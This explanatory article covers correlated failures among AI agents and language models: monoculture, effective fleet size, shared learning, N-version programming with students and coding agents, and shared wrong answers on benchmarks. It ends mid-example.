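# Correlated Failures in Fleets of AI Agents, and What Shared Learning Does About Them

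## What it means for agents to fail together

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, today usually a large language model, takes in information about an environment and chooses actions there with little human supervision. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such an agent as a language model plus scaffolding (tools, rules for exchanging messages and a way of keeping notes). A fleet is many agents running at the same time on the same or closely related software. Their failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each agent failed independently at its own rate.

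Suppose a company uses a hundred copies of one agent to enter suppliers' invoices into its accounts. A large supplier changes its template and prints the delivery date where the due date used to be, and all hundred copies receive invoices in the new layout. If one copy misreads the date, most of the others very probably will too, because they run the same model with the same instructions. A hundred clerks would also make mistakes, but a few would notice that the date looked odd, and one of them would tell the rest.

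Copies of an agent have no equivalent of a worker walking across the office to tell colleagues about a correction. An agent's behaviour comes mostly from its base model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusted) normally stay fixed while the agent works. When an agent processes an invoice, the invoice, the results of tool calls and any correction a person types are held in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. An agent without lasting memory loses that text when the task ends, and it starts the next invoice from the same weights and instructions. A correction made on one invoice therefore has no effect on the next, and it does not reach the other copies.

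Copies do differ a little, because a language model usually picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how far the choice strays from the likeliest word. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature for copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, that answered questions about common misconceptions. At a temperature of 0.3, the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.85, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the errors always occur together. At 1.0 the correlation was 0.54, with accuracy still close to 70%. At 1.5 it was 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%. This randomness makes copies less likely to share mistakes that the model was only somewhat inclined to make, but they will still tend to share a mistake that the weights make nearly certain.

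### Common cause, contagion and coincidence

The copies of the invoice agent fail together without communicating because they share a common cause, the model and its instructions. In contagion, by contrast, one agent passes an error to another through messages, files or memory. Safety engineers made this distinction long before language models. The glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, which quotes the safety standard for road vehicles, defines common cause failures as failures of two or more elements from a single event or root cause. It excludes cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail. A software flaw behind one of Waymo's robotaxi recalls is a common cause in this sense.

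Reid and colleagues give an invented example of contagion in a factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory's schedule around them, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. These three agents do their jobs correctly, but they all rely on the forecasting agent's wrong number.

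A common cause can also lie outside the model. Agents on quite different models still fail together if they all consult the same corrupted search index or use the same broken tool, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues about groups of agents that vote before acting. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about pipelines, where adding copies of the last agent cannot protect against an error that all of them receive from the same earlier stage. That error reaches the copies by contagion and then acts on them as a common cause, so one incident can involve both mechanisms. The two can also strengthen each other. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents on a shared model have the same blind spots and are therefore worse at correcting a faulty input from another agent. If the purchasing agent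 in the factory had been good at spotting a tenfold jump in demand, the forecasting agent's mistake would have done very little harm.

Running each agent alone on the same inputs distinguishes the two mechanisms, because joint failures from a common cause will still appear and those from contagion will stop. The remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. Checking messages does nothing for a hundred isolated copies with the same flaw, and adding a second base model gives only limited protection if its agents accept whatever the first group writes into a shared file.

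Agents can fail at the same time by chance. Suppose each of a hundred agents fails on 2% of its tasks, and nothing connects them. If each agent does one task, two or more will fail about 60% of the time. Logs will therefore contain many simultaneous failures, which aren't evidence of a connection until someone has worked out how many to expect by chance.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose that in each round, N agents each face one task and each fails with probability p. The average number of failures per round is Np whether or not the agents resemble each other, so a manager who watches only the average failure rate cannot tell a fleet of independent agents from a fleet of identical ones. With N = 100 and p = 0.02, the average is two failures. If the agents are independent, most rounds have between zero and four failures, and the chance that all hundred fail is about one in 10^170.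 If they are identical and receive the same input, all hundred fail in two rounds out of a hundred on average, and none fail in the other 98.

The pairwise correlation ρ covers the cases in between. For two agents with the same failure probability p, the probability that both fail is p² + ρp(1−p). At p = 0.02 and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.0063, about sixteen times the 0.0004 expected if failures were independent. Once one agent has failed, the chance that a given other agent fails in the same round rises from 2% to 31%.

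From pairs one can get to the whole fleet. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the standard derivation for yes/no outcomes with equal correlations. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Each agent's outcome has variance p(1−p), and each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of different agents contributes a covariance of ρp(1−p). Adding these and dividing by N² gives the variance of the failing share, that is, of the fraction of the fleet that fails in a round:

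Var = p(1−p) [ρ + (1−ρ)/N]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the fleet grows, but the first does not depend on N, so the variance never drops below p(1−p)ρ. Adding agents averages out the failures that are specific to single agents but does not reduce the effect of shared ones.

Setting this variance equal to that of a smaller group of independent agents gives the effective number:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

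*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows, in an analysis of language models as judges, that this number cannot exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive. For a hundred agents that each fail on 2% of tasks, the two formulas give the following.

| Correlation ρ | Average failures per round | Standard deviation of failures | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.0 | 50 |
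| 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 14.0 | 1 |

For a hundred agents, a correlation of 0.01, which few tests would detect, halves the effective number. At 0.3, a hundred agents count as about 3.3, and a thousand would count as barely more. Measured correlations between copies of one model are higher still. Begin and colleagues ran four small open models separately and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.83 between copies of the same model, against 0.40 for pairs of different models. When they put copies of Llama into a simulated prediction market, the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40. They acknowledge that the correlations may be higher because they tested small models on questions that language models tend to get wrong.

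For a hundred agents with ρ = 0.3, the effective number of 3.3 describes how unevenly their failures arrive and how little protection the fleet offers if its members are supposed to check or replace one another. It doesn't measure how much work the fleet can do, since a hundred agents still process a hundred invoices.

ρ also doesn't determine how bad the worst round will be. In one hypothetical fleet of a hundred agents, all the agents share the same outcome on a random 30% of rounds, failing together with probability 0.02, and they fail independently on the remaining rounds. All hundred then fail together about once in 167 rounds. A second fleet with the same p and ρ never fails on 94% of inputs, but on the other 6% each agent fails independently with probability 0.31. Its bad rounds bring around 31 failures, and all hundred agents will practically never fail together. Eckhardt and Lee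 (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that one correlation coefficient could fully describe joint failures, because the tendency to fail together is likely to vary with the input.

Their own model starts from a population of programmers who all write software to one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of that population whose programs give a wrong output. Two programmers picked at random work separately, so their programs both fail on a given input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this probability exceeds the square of the average failure rate by the variance of θ. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which hardly ever happens. Keeping agents apart, with different models and no contact, still does not make ρ zero, because some inputs, such as badly printed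 invoices, are hard for all of them.

### Monoculture

People call a group of agents that run on one model a monoculture. The word comes from agriculture, where a single disease can destroy a field of genetically uniform plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used it for employers and lenders that all screen applicants with the same algorithm. They proved that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even without an unexpected shock, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one firm that uses it alone.

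Reid and colleagues describe "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on the same or similar models fail simultaneously on the same inputs, removing the reliability that redundancy seemed to provide. In their example, a bank uses five specialised fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a turn of phrase that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents clear the transactions, the system reports high confidence because they agree, and the fraud continues until human auditors find the pattern. The agents' agreement adds almost no information to the first agent's verdict. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents talk each other into an error. Monoculture is a common cause of failure that is present from the time the system is specified.

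Most fleets run on a single model by default, because adding a second costs money and makes maintenance less convenient. Buying from several suppliers helps less than it seems to, because models from different firms have overlapping training data and go through similar training procedures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how varied a system is. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether decision-makers that share components reject the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended a good deal on how developers adapted the model to each task.

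The farming analogy proves little by itself, as *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues in a discussion of hiring, lending and criminal justice. The objection has some force for fleets too, since the average number of failures is the same in every row of the table above. If each wrong invoice costs fifty dollars to fix and nothing else depends on it, an operator can be indifferent to ρ. A uniform fleet may even be cheaper to run, because one repair fixes every copy. Correlation does harm where damage grows faster than the number of failures, as when enough cars stall at once to block a city, or where some agents are meant to catch others' errors.

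Tunctürk and colleagues studied a case of the latter. They had three different models read hazard statements for chemicals from a European regulator's pages, and took a majority vote. Using an old method from reliability engineering, they split each model's failure probability into a part with a shared cause, which makes all three fail at once, and an independent remainder. If every cause of the strongest model's failures is shared, the vote can never beat that model alone. Even under milder assumptions, the vote did not clearly beat the best model in their trial. On substances with several hazard statements, the best model made no errors in 70 runs and the vote made one. Voting did protect against the weakest model, which failed in 30 of its 70 runs. The study covered only nine substances, too few to rank the vote against the best model with any confidence.

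### Shared learning and staged release

Varying the agents is meant to lower ρ, while shared learning is meant mainly to lower p. Shared learning is any process by which one agent's experience changes how other agents act. It uses trajectories, which are records of what an agent saw and did on one task, along with the outcome.

One way to spread a lesson across a fleet is through a shared memory, a store outside the model that several agents write to and read from. After the first misread invoice, software or a person could add a note there ("this supplier now prints the delivery date at the top right"). Within minutes, every copy that retrieved the note would handle the next invoice correctly, with no change to the base model. Developers can also change the agents themselves. They collect trajectories, train the model further on them or rewrite the surrounding software, and send the new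 version to the fleet. This takes longer, but the lesson then no longer depends on an agent finding the right note at the right time.

Whether agents share a memory or receive the same update, what one learns reaches the others, including its mistakes. A false lesson in a shared memory spreads by contagion, and a faulty update is a new common cause of failure. Even correct lessons can make failures more correlated, as can happen in ordinary software. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging affects several versions of a program. Each version becomes more reliable, but the versions may also become more alike. Suppose that, in a fleet of 100 agents, shared learning halves each agent's probability of failure, p, from 0.02 to 0.01 but doubles the correlation between failures, ρ, from 0.3 to 0.6. The average falls from two failures per round to one,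 but the standard deviation barely changes, from 7.8 to 7.7. When one agent fails, the chance that a given other agent fails with it rises from 31% to 60%. Most operators would still accept that change, but not those whose main fear is all their agents failing at once.

Staged release limits the damage from a bad change. The operator gives the change to a small part of the fleet and widens the release only if no fault appears. If five agents in a hundred have the new version and it is broken, five fail. Staged release doesn't change ρ among agents with the same version, but it limits how many agents have the new version while it is unproven. It works only if the fault appears before the release widens. An unusual input that a fleet of a hundred receives once a day will reach a group of five only once in twenty days on average, so a release that widens after a week will often miss a fault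 triggered by that input.

### What counts as evidence of correlation

To show that agents fail together, we have to compare them on the same inputs. If one agent handled Monday's invoices and another Tuesday's, we can't tell whether the second would have made the first's mistakes. We also need a standard of correctness from outside the group. For the fraud example, Reid and colleagues suggest giving all five agents the same test transactions, including some new kinds of fraud, and measuring how similar their responses are. Five agents that are all correct would also respond similarly, so the evidence of shared failure comes from cases where the right answer is known and every agent misses it.

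The tester then compares the number of joint failures with the number expected if the agents failed independently, which is the product of their separate failure rates times the number of inputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports this comparison for nine language models from seven families. Each model labelled the same 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Each model erred on between 28% and 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to get the same pair wrong less than once in the 1,000 pairs, but they did so 51 times. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

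Difficulty alone could explain part of such an excess, as Eckhardt and Lee's result implies. Kohli therefore grouped the pairs by how much the human annotators had disagreed and shuffled each model's errors within each group. This keeps every model's error rate and the rough difficulty of the items, but removes any other link between the models' errors. Across 10,000 shuffles, the mean correlation averaged 0.06 and never reached 0.39. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a sentence can be easy for people and hard for every language model. But such difficulty is still a weakness the models share, and it will affect an operator who relies on nine of them.

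Models can also fail together less often than independence predicts. In the hazard-statement trial, independence predicted about three runs in which the two weaker models would both fail. Any such run would have lost the vote, and the vote failed only once, so this happened at most once. However, nine substances are too few to build on, and asking about each one ten times does not produce ninety independent samples. Tunctürk and colleagues put their effective sample size between 9 and 267.

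Testing for joint failures takes far more inputs when failures are rare. Two independent agents that each fail 2% of the time will fail together on one input in 2,500, so a test with a few hundred inputs would probably show no joint failures, and at ρ = 0.3 it might show only one or two. Computer programs suit this kind of test because they can easily be run on many inputs, and researchers have tried it on forty-eight programs written by coding agents.

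## Forty-eight programs by coding agents, tested for shared faults

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads a description of a task, writes a program to do it, runs the program and fixes any errors. The finished program runs without the agent, and anyone with a reference solution can test it on a million inputs and list the ones it gets wrong.

The experiment on the forty-eight programs revives N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. In this method, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the majority decides the output. If no two versions fail on the same input, the majority output is always correct.

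### The 1986 experiment

Engineers were relying on this idea by the 1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention the Airbus A310, where two different programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for the signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when their outputs differed. These checks miss a fault when both programs make the same mistake, because their outputs still agree.

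To find out how often that happens, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar, checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and uses the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students received fifteen worked examples and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that a common set would not remove the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 output values for each input with those of a reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

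Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment and its recent successor, gives about 127 as the number expected if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. Every shared fault in the first analysis appeared in programs from both universities, despite their different teaching.

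Four students compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. This makes no difference with exact numbers, but the specification required every comparison to use only six significant digits, and the rounding changed the answer close to a threshold. Other students overlooked one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

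Knight and Leveson concluded that the benefit of voting may be smaller than it would be if programs failed independently, not that voting is useless. Some proponents of the method objected so strongly that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### The replication with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them. Each combination of system and model attempted the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the 1986 specification word for word, fifteen examples and the function for comparing numbers, with no hint about which algorithm to use.

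Of the 21 attempts that failed, 12 produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. All six Cursor attempts passed, as did 13 of 15 by Claude Code, but only 8 of 15 by Gemini. The 48 remaining programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and a new reference program in Python supplied the correct answers.

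Individually, these programs were better than the students'. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, against six of 27 in 1986, and the median number of failures fell from 97 to zero. The comparison slightly overstates the agents' advantage over human programmers. According to Shape of Code, later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson's students. The specification has also been public for decades, so some of the models may have seen solutions during training.

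To test for independence, Ron and colleagues used the 1986 formula. If program i fails on a share pᵢ of the inputs, and the programs fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on a given input is

P(two or more) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) − Σ pᵢ ∏_{j≠i}(1 − pⱼ)

The product is the probability that no program fails, and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. Across a million inputs, the formula predicts 115.36 joint failures. Ron and colleagues observed 429, which is 29.20 standard deviations above the prediction.

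The agents' lower z doesn't show that their programs were closer to independence than the students' programs in the 1986 experiment, where z was 100.51. One agent-written program failed on 10,469 inputs, and a program that fails so often will often coincide with others by chance, which raises the predicted number of joint failures. Without that program, the formula would predict only about 31 joint failures, and the observed number would still be 429. The count also treats an input on which eighteen programs fail the same as one on which two fail. Counting every pair of programs that fail on the same input gives about 64,000 coincidences, where independence predicts about 116.

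### Identical failures across makers and languages

Almost all of those 64,000 coincidences come from one block of inputs. The published counts of pairs and groups of three imply that eighteen programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of the eighteen failed nowhere else in the million. Eight of the sixteen were in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal, and they came from four of the five agent systems. The other two programs had additional faults of their own, and one of them was the program with 10,469 failures. Apart from the block, two programs shared ten failing inputs and one failed by itself.

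The excess is even clearer within a single language. The Python, Rust and Pascal programs each had 419 joint failures, against a predicted 24, 4.9 and 2.7 respectively. Shape of Code gives slightly different numbers for each language, but the gap is just as wide.

The correlation between two programs' failures is defined only when both fail at least once. It was 1, meaning the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, in 81 of the 146 such pairs written in different languages and in 87 of the 158 written by different agent systems. Switching to another language or another vendor's agent therefore often produced a program with the same fault.

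Codex is the exception, as all eleven of its admitted programs got every input right. This fault was therefore not inevitable for every current model. Eleven programs from five related models can't show whether this result came from skill at geometry or luck with one problem.

### The wrong circle

The 419 failures come from two of the fifteen conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Condition 9 is true if some set of three points, spaced a certain way in the data, cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 adds a second circle. To check condition 9, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses the three points. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

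The two circles are the same if every angle of the triangle is smaller than 90°, but they differ if one angle is larger. For the points (0,0), (8,0) and (4,2), a circle of radius 4 around (4,0) passes through the first two and contains the third, which is 2 away from the centre. The circumcircle has its centre at (4,−3) and a radius of 5. If the condition specifies a radius of 4.5, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

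This is a plain error in geometry, yet it causes failures on only 419 inputs in a million. The mistake matters only when the given radius falls between the two circles' radii. Even then, the condition needs only one set of three points that doesn't fit, and among many points there is often another set that really doesn't, so the program still gives the right answer. A program with this fault has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random acceptance tests. The program with 10,469 failures also passed, although its chance of doing so was only about one in eight.

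Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. The circle condition seems hard rather than ambiguous, since its wording, that the points "cannot be contained within or on a circle", leaves little room for reading it as the circumcircle. Knight and Leveson, who had corrected the specification after an earlier team had trouble with it, also thought that unclear wording caused none of their students' shared faults.

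Ambiguity in the specification better explains some failures on conditions 3 and 10, which concern the angle formed by three points. The glossary allows a programmer to measure the angle in either direction. Both directions give the same result with exact numbers, but they can disagree when numbers are rounded to six significant digits and the angle is very close to the threshold. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured in the opposite direction from the reference program, and Ron and colleagues counted the resulting differences as failures. Arguably, those programs did what the glossary allowed. The students who compared cosines had run into the same rounding rule.

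Rewording an ambiguous sentence should help every agent that reads it. Nobody has rerun the agents with a warning about circumcircles, so we don't know whether one would have helped the eighteen programs. Every agent worked from the same specification, so the experiment doesn't separate the specification's influence from that of overlapping training data. Shape of Code's author, who has followed this literature for years, knows of no published study on how much a shared specification contributes to shared mistakes.

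### Why separate work does not prevent joint failure

The agents had no contact with each other, so their correlated failures had a common cause and did not spread by contagion. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, failures are correlated whenever θ(x), the share of all possible programs that fail on input x, varies between inputs.

Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures. A program picked at random then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If two such programs failed independently, they would both fail on 0.5% of 0.5%, or 0.0025%, of inputs. But they can fail only on the hard inputs, and on each of those the chance that both fail is one in four. They therefore both fail on 0.25% of inputs, a hundred times the independent prediction. The difference between the two figures is the variance of θ.

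Adding a third program and taking a majority vote doesn't help here. The majority is wrong if at least two of the three programs fail, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³ on a given input. At θ = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so the vote fails on as many inputs as one program does. Voting helps on inputs where only a minority of programs fail. At θ = 0.1, for example, it cuts the probability of failure from 10% to 2.8%. It does harm on inputs where most programs fail, and at θ = 0.6 it raises the probability of failure from 60% to about 65%.

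Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population in which a tenth of all programs fail on the hardest inputs and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a group of five would have a failure rate below one in a billion. Because the same inputs are hard for many programs, it takes seventeen. In another example, where a few inputs cause more than half of the programs to fail, the group's failure rate falls as programs are added, up to seven, and then rises.

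So far, all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Let θ_A(x) be the proportion of method A's programs that fail on input x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. If one program of each kind runs on a random input, the probability that both fail is

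E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where E stands for the average over inputs. With a single method, the covariance is simply the variance of θ, which can't be negative. With two methods it can be. If method A's programs struggle with one 1% of inputs and method B's with a different 1%, half of the programs failing in each case, then an A and a B never fail together, although independence predicts that they would do so 25 times in a million. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached the same conclusion for redundant hardware: with forced diversity it is theoretically possible to do better than independence.

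The same equation covers an agent that writes code and another that reviews it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses one function for the chance that the writer introduces a flaw and the other for the chance that the reviewer misses it. If both agents find the same cases difficult, more flaws escape than if their errors were independent. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis, and the effect still needs to be measured when models from the same family write, defend and attack a piece of software.

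Ron and colleagues doubt that their own mixture of agents, models and languages amounts to different methods in Littlewood and Miller's sense, and the block of 419 inputs supports that doubt. Writing in Rust changes how an agent writes the formula for a circle, but not which circle it picks. The experiment let the agents choose their own algorithms. A stronger test would give some agents a different algorithm, such as one that tries the circles whose diameters are the triangle's sides before considering the circumcircle.

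### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then formed every group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all, and counted a group as failing on an input if at least two members failed. The mean number of failures fell by two thirds, from 387.44 to 130.99. They regard this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is "a useful engineering strategy".

That claim depends heavily on one program, which accounts for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures across all 48 programs. Leaving it out changes the average substantially.

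| Failures in a million inputs | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, all 48 programs | 387 | 131 |
| Mean, without the worst program | 173 | 123 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

Without the outlier, voting lowers the mean by 29%, for three times the work of writing and running the program. The circle fault accounts for almost all of what remains. Eighteen of the 48 programs have it, so θ is about 0.375 on each of the 419 inputs, and voting stops helping at 0.5. Voting in groups of three reduces the chance of failing on these inputs only from 37.5% to 31%, and groups of five would still fail about 27% of the time. A vote among all 48 programs would get every one of the 419 inputs right, by 30 to 18, but few operators would pay for 48 versions. If 30 programs had had the fault, the same vote would have been wrong on all 419.

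The last row of the table is the best argument for voting. An operator who picks one program at random has a one in 48 chance of getting the bad one. In a group of three, its two neighbours outvote it wherever it is wrong alone, and no group did worse than 419 failures. This is useful insurance for anyone who cannot tell beforehand which program is bad. (With a reliable reference program and a million tests, one would just use one of the 27 programs that never failed.)

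The vote also discards information about disagreement. In 4,590 of the 5,406 groups that failed on the block of 419 inputs, one program had the right answer and was outvoted two to one. All three programs had the fault in only 816 groups, or 4.7% of all groups. A system that stops on disagreement, as the Swedish signals did, would therefore have caught the problem in most of the groups that failed. It would also have stopped for the outlier's roughly 10,000 failures that no other program shared, and someone would have had to deal with each stop.

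Researchers have long disagreed about how much voting helps. In their review *Modeling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) considered the evidence clear that several versions are more reliable than one, but found no agreement on how much more. They also thought it difficult to establish how reliable any particular multi-version system is, because one cannot simply multiply the failure rates of its versions.

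### Beyond one specification

These results all come from one specification, for a small, self-contained calculation with precise inputs. That is very unlike an agent's work in a company's accounts or in a system that runs for months. One geometric mistake produced nearly all the joint failures, and a different task might have led to no such shared mistakes or to several. Ron and colleagues also took just one program from each combination of agent system, model and language. Agents choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt by the same agent might have avoided the mistake, and the experiment cannot show how similar a single agent's programs would be.

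In a second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. Each program was a single answer, without the testing and correction an agent would do, and many of the models were small or already old. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of the remaining programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did.

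Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the members of a group came from the same model, the figures were only 27% and 24%. Going from three versions to five barely changed these shares, as one would expect if the remaining failures are mostly shared.

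Oddly, groups of five versions from a single model were more reliable than mixed groups of five, at 0.94 against 0.91. This is probably because a model produces five programs that pass the basic tests mainly on problems it handles well. Those programs started out better, so voting added little. An operator who replaces a strong model with a weaker one for variety can easily lose more reliability through the weaker model's mistakes than the group gains from voting.

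The choice of model affected joint failure much more than the programming language did, and the style of prompt hardly affected it. Programs from different prompts were almost as likely to fail together as programs from the same prompt, even though one of the three prompts told the models to produce unconventional or creative solutions. Some pairs of models complemented each other fairly well. On a scale where 0 means independence, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while two weaker models from different makers, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40.

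## Language models that give the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests are convenient for measuring how often language models make the same mistake. Every question has a known right answer and a short list of wrong ones, and public leaderboards hold hundreds of models' answers to the same questions.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found early evidence of shared mistakes in such data. Every pair among 37 models chose the same wrong option more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied many more models and examined which pairs agree most.

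### Agreement when both models are wrong

Two models agree whenever both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same option.

Suppose two models both miss a question with one right option and four wrong ones, and each picks a wrong option at random. The chance that they pick the same one is one in four, or 25%. With k options in total, the chance is 1/(k−1).

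The first dataset came from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would agree 33% of the time by chance. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. The second dataset came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. Most of those questions had ten options, so chance agreement was 12.7%, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

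Some pairs of models were nearly duplicates. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed, which is unsurprising because Meta built one on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between these two, so a company could have bought both for variety without knowing that they were, in practice, nearly the same model.

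In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. These 1,800 pairings have no right answer, so Kim and colleagues compared the models with human ratings, which existed for only 450 of the pairings. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. For an average pair of models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because if the human rater was unusually harsh on one résumé, all 20 models look too generous on it.

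### Shared makers and higher accuracy

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how each feature of a pair relates to agreement on errors, holding the other features constant. The table shows the agreement rates that their coefficients imply. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above or below the average accuracy on that leaderboard. The two models have different developers and architectures except where noted.

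| Pair of models | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Both average | 60% | 40% |
| Both strong | 74% | 45% |
| Both weak | 52% | 39% |
| One strong, one weak | 58% | 38% |
| Both average, same developer | 62% | 46% |
| Both average, same architecture | not tested | 47% |

On Helm, two strong models agree 14 points more often than two average ones, while sharing a developer raises agreement by only 2 points. On Hugging Face, a shared developer or architecture raises agreement more than high accuracy does. Two weak models there agree about as often as two average ones, and pairs with mismatched accuracy agree least, so similar accuracy seems to matter as much as high accuracy. Models of similar size also tend to agree more. In the résumé data, Kim and colleagues found no clear effect of a shared company.

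The features explain 34% of the variation in agreement on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. The regression is less precise than its small standard errors suggest, because it treats the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as separate observations, although they come from only 349 models and a single odd model affects 348 pairs.

More accurate models also tend to have more correlated errors when they judge other models' work. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of the most accurate judges, all leading commercial models, had an average correlation of 0.56. These judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, even when they came from different providers. At that correlation, a panel of such judges, however large, provides no more evidence than 1.8 independent judges.

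### More similar models, or harder questions?

Kim and colleagues interpret the link between accuracy and agreement on errors as a sign that models are converging in the errors they make. They also mention research that found similar internal representations in different models, which could explain the convergence. But agreement on errors can rise with accuracy even if the models don't become any more alike, because stronger models get different questions wrong than weaker models do.

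A hypothetical test has 1,000 five-option questions, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are trick questions. Weak models miss 40% of the ordinary questions and strong models miss 5%, and the four wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Every model gets the trick questions wrong 80% of the time, and on each one, 90% of the errors go to the same wrong option. The models answer each question independently of one another.

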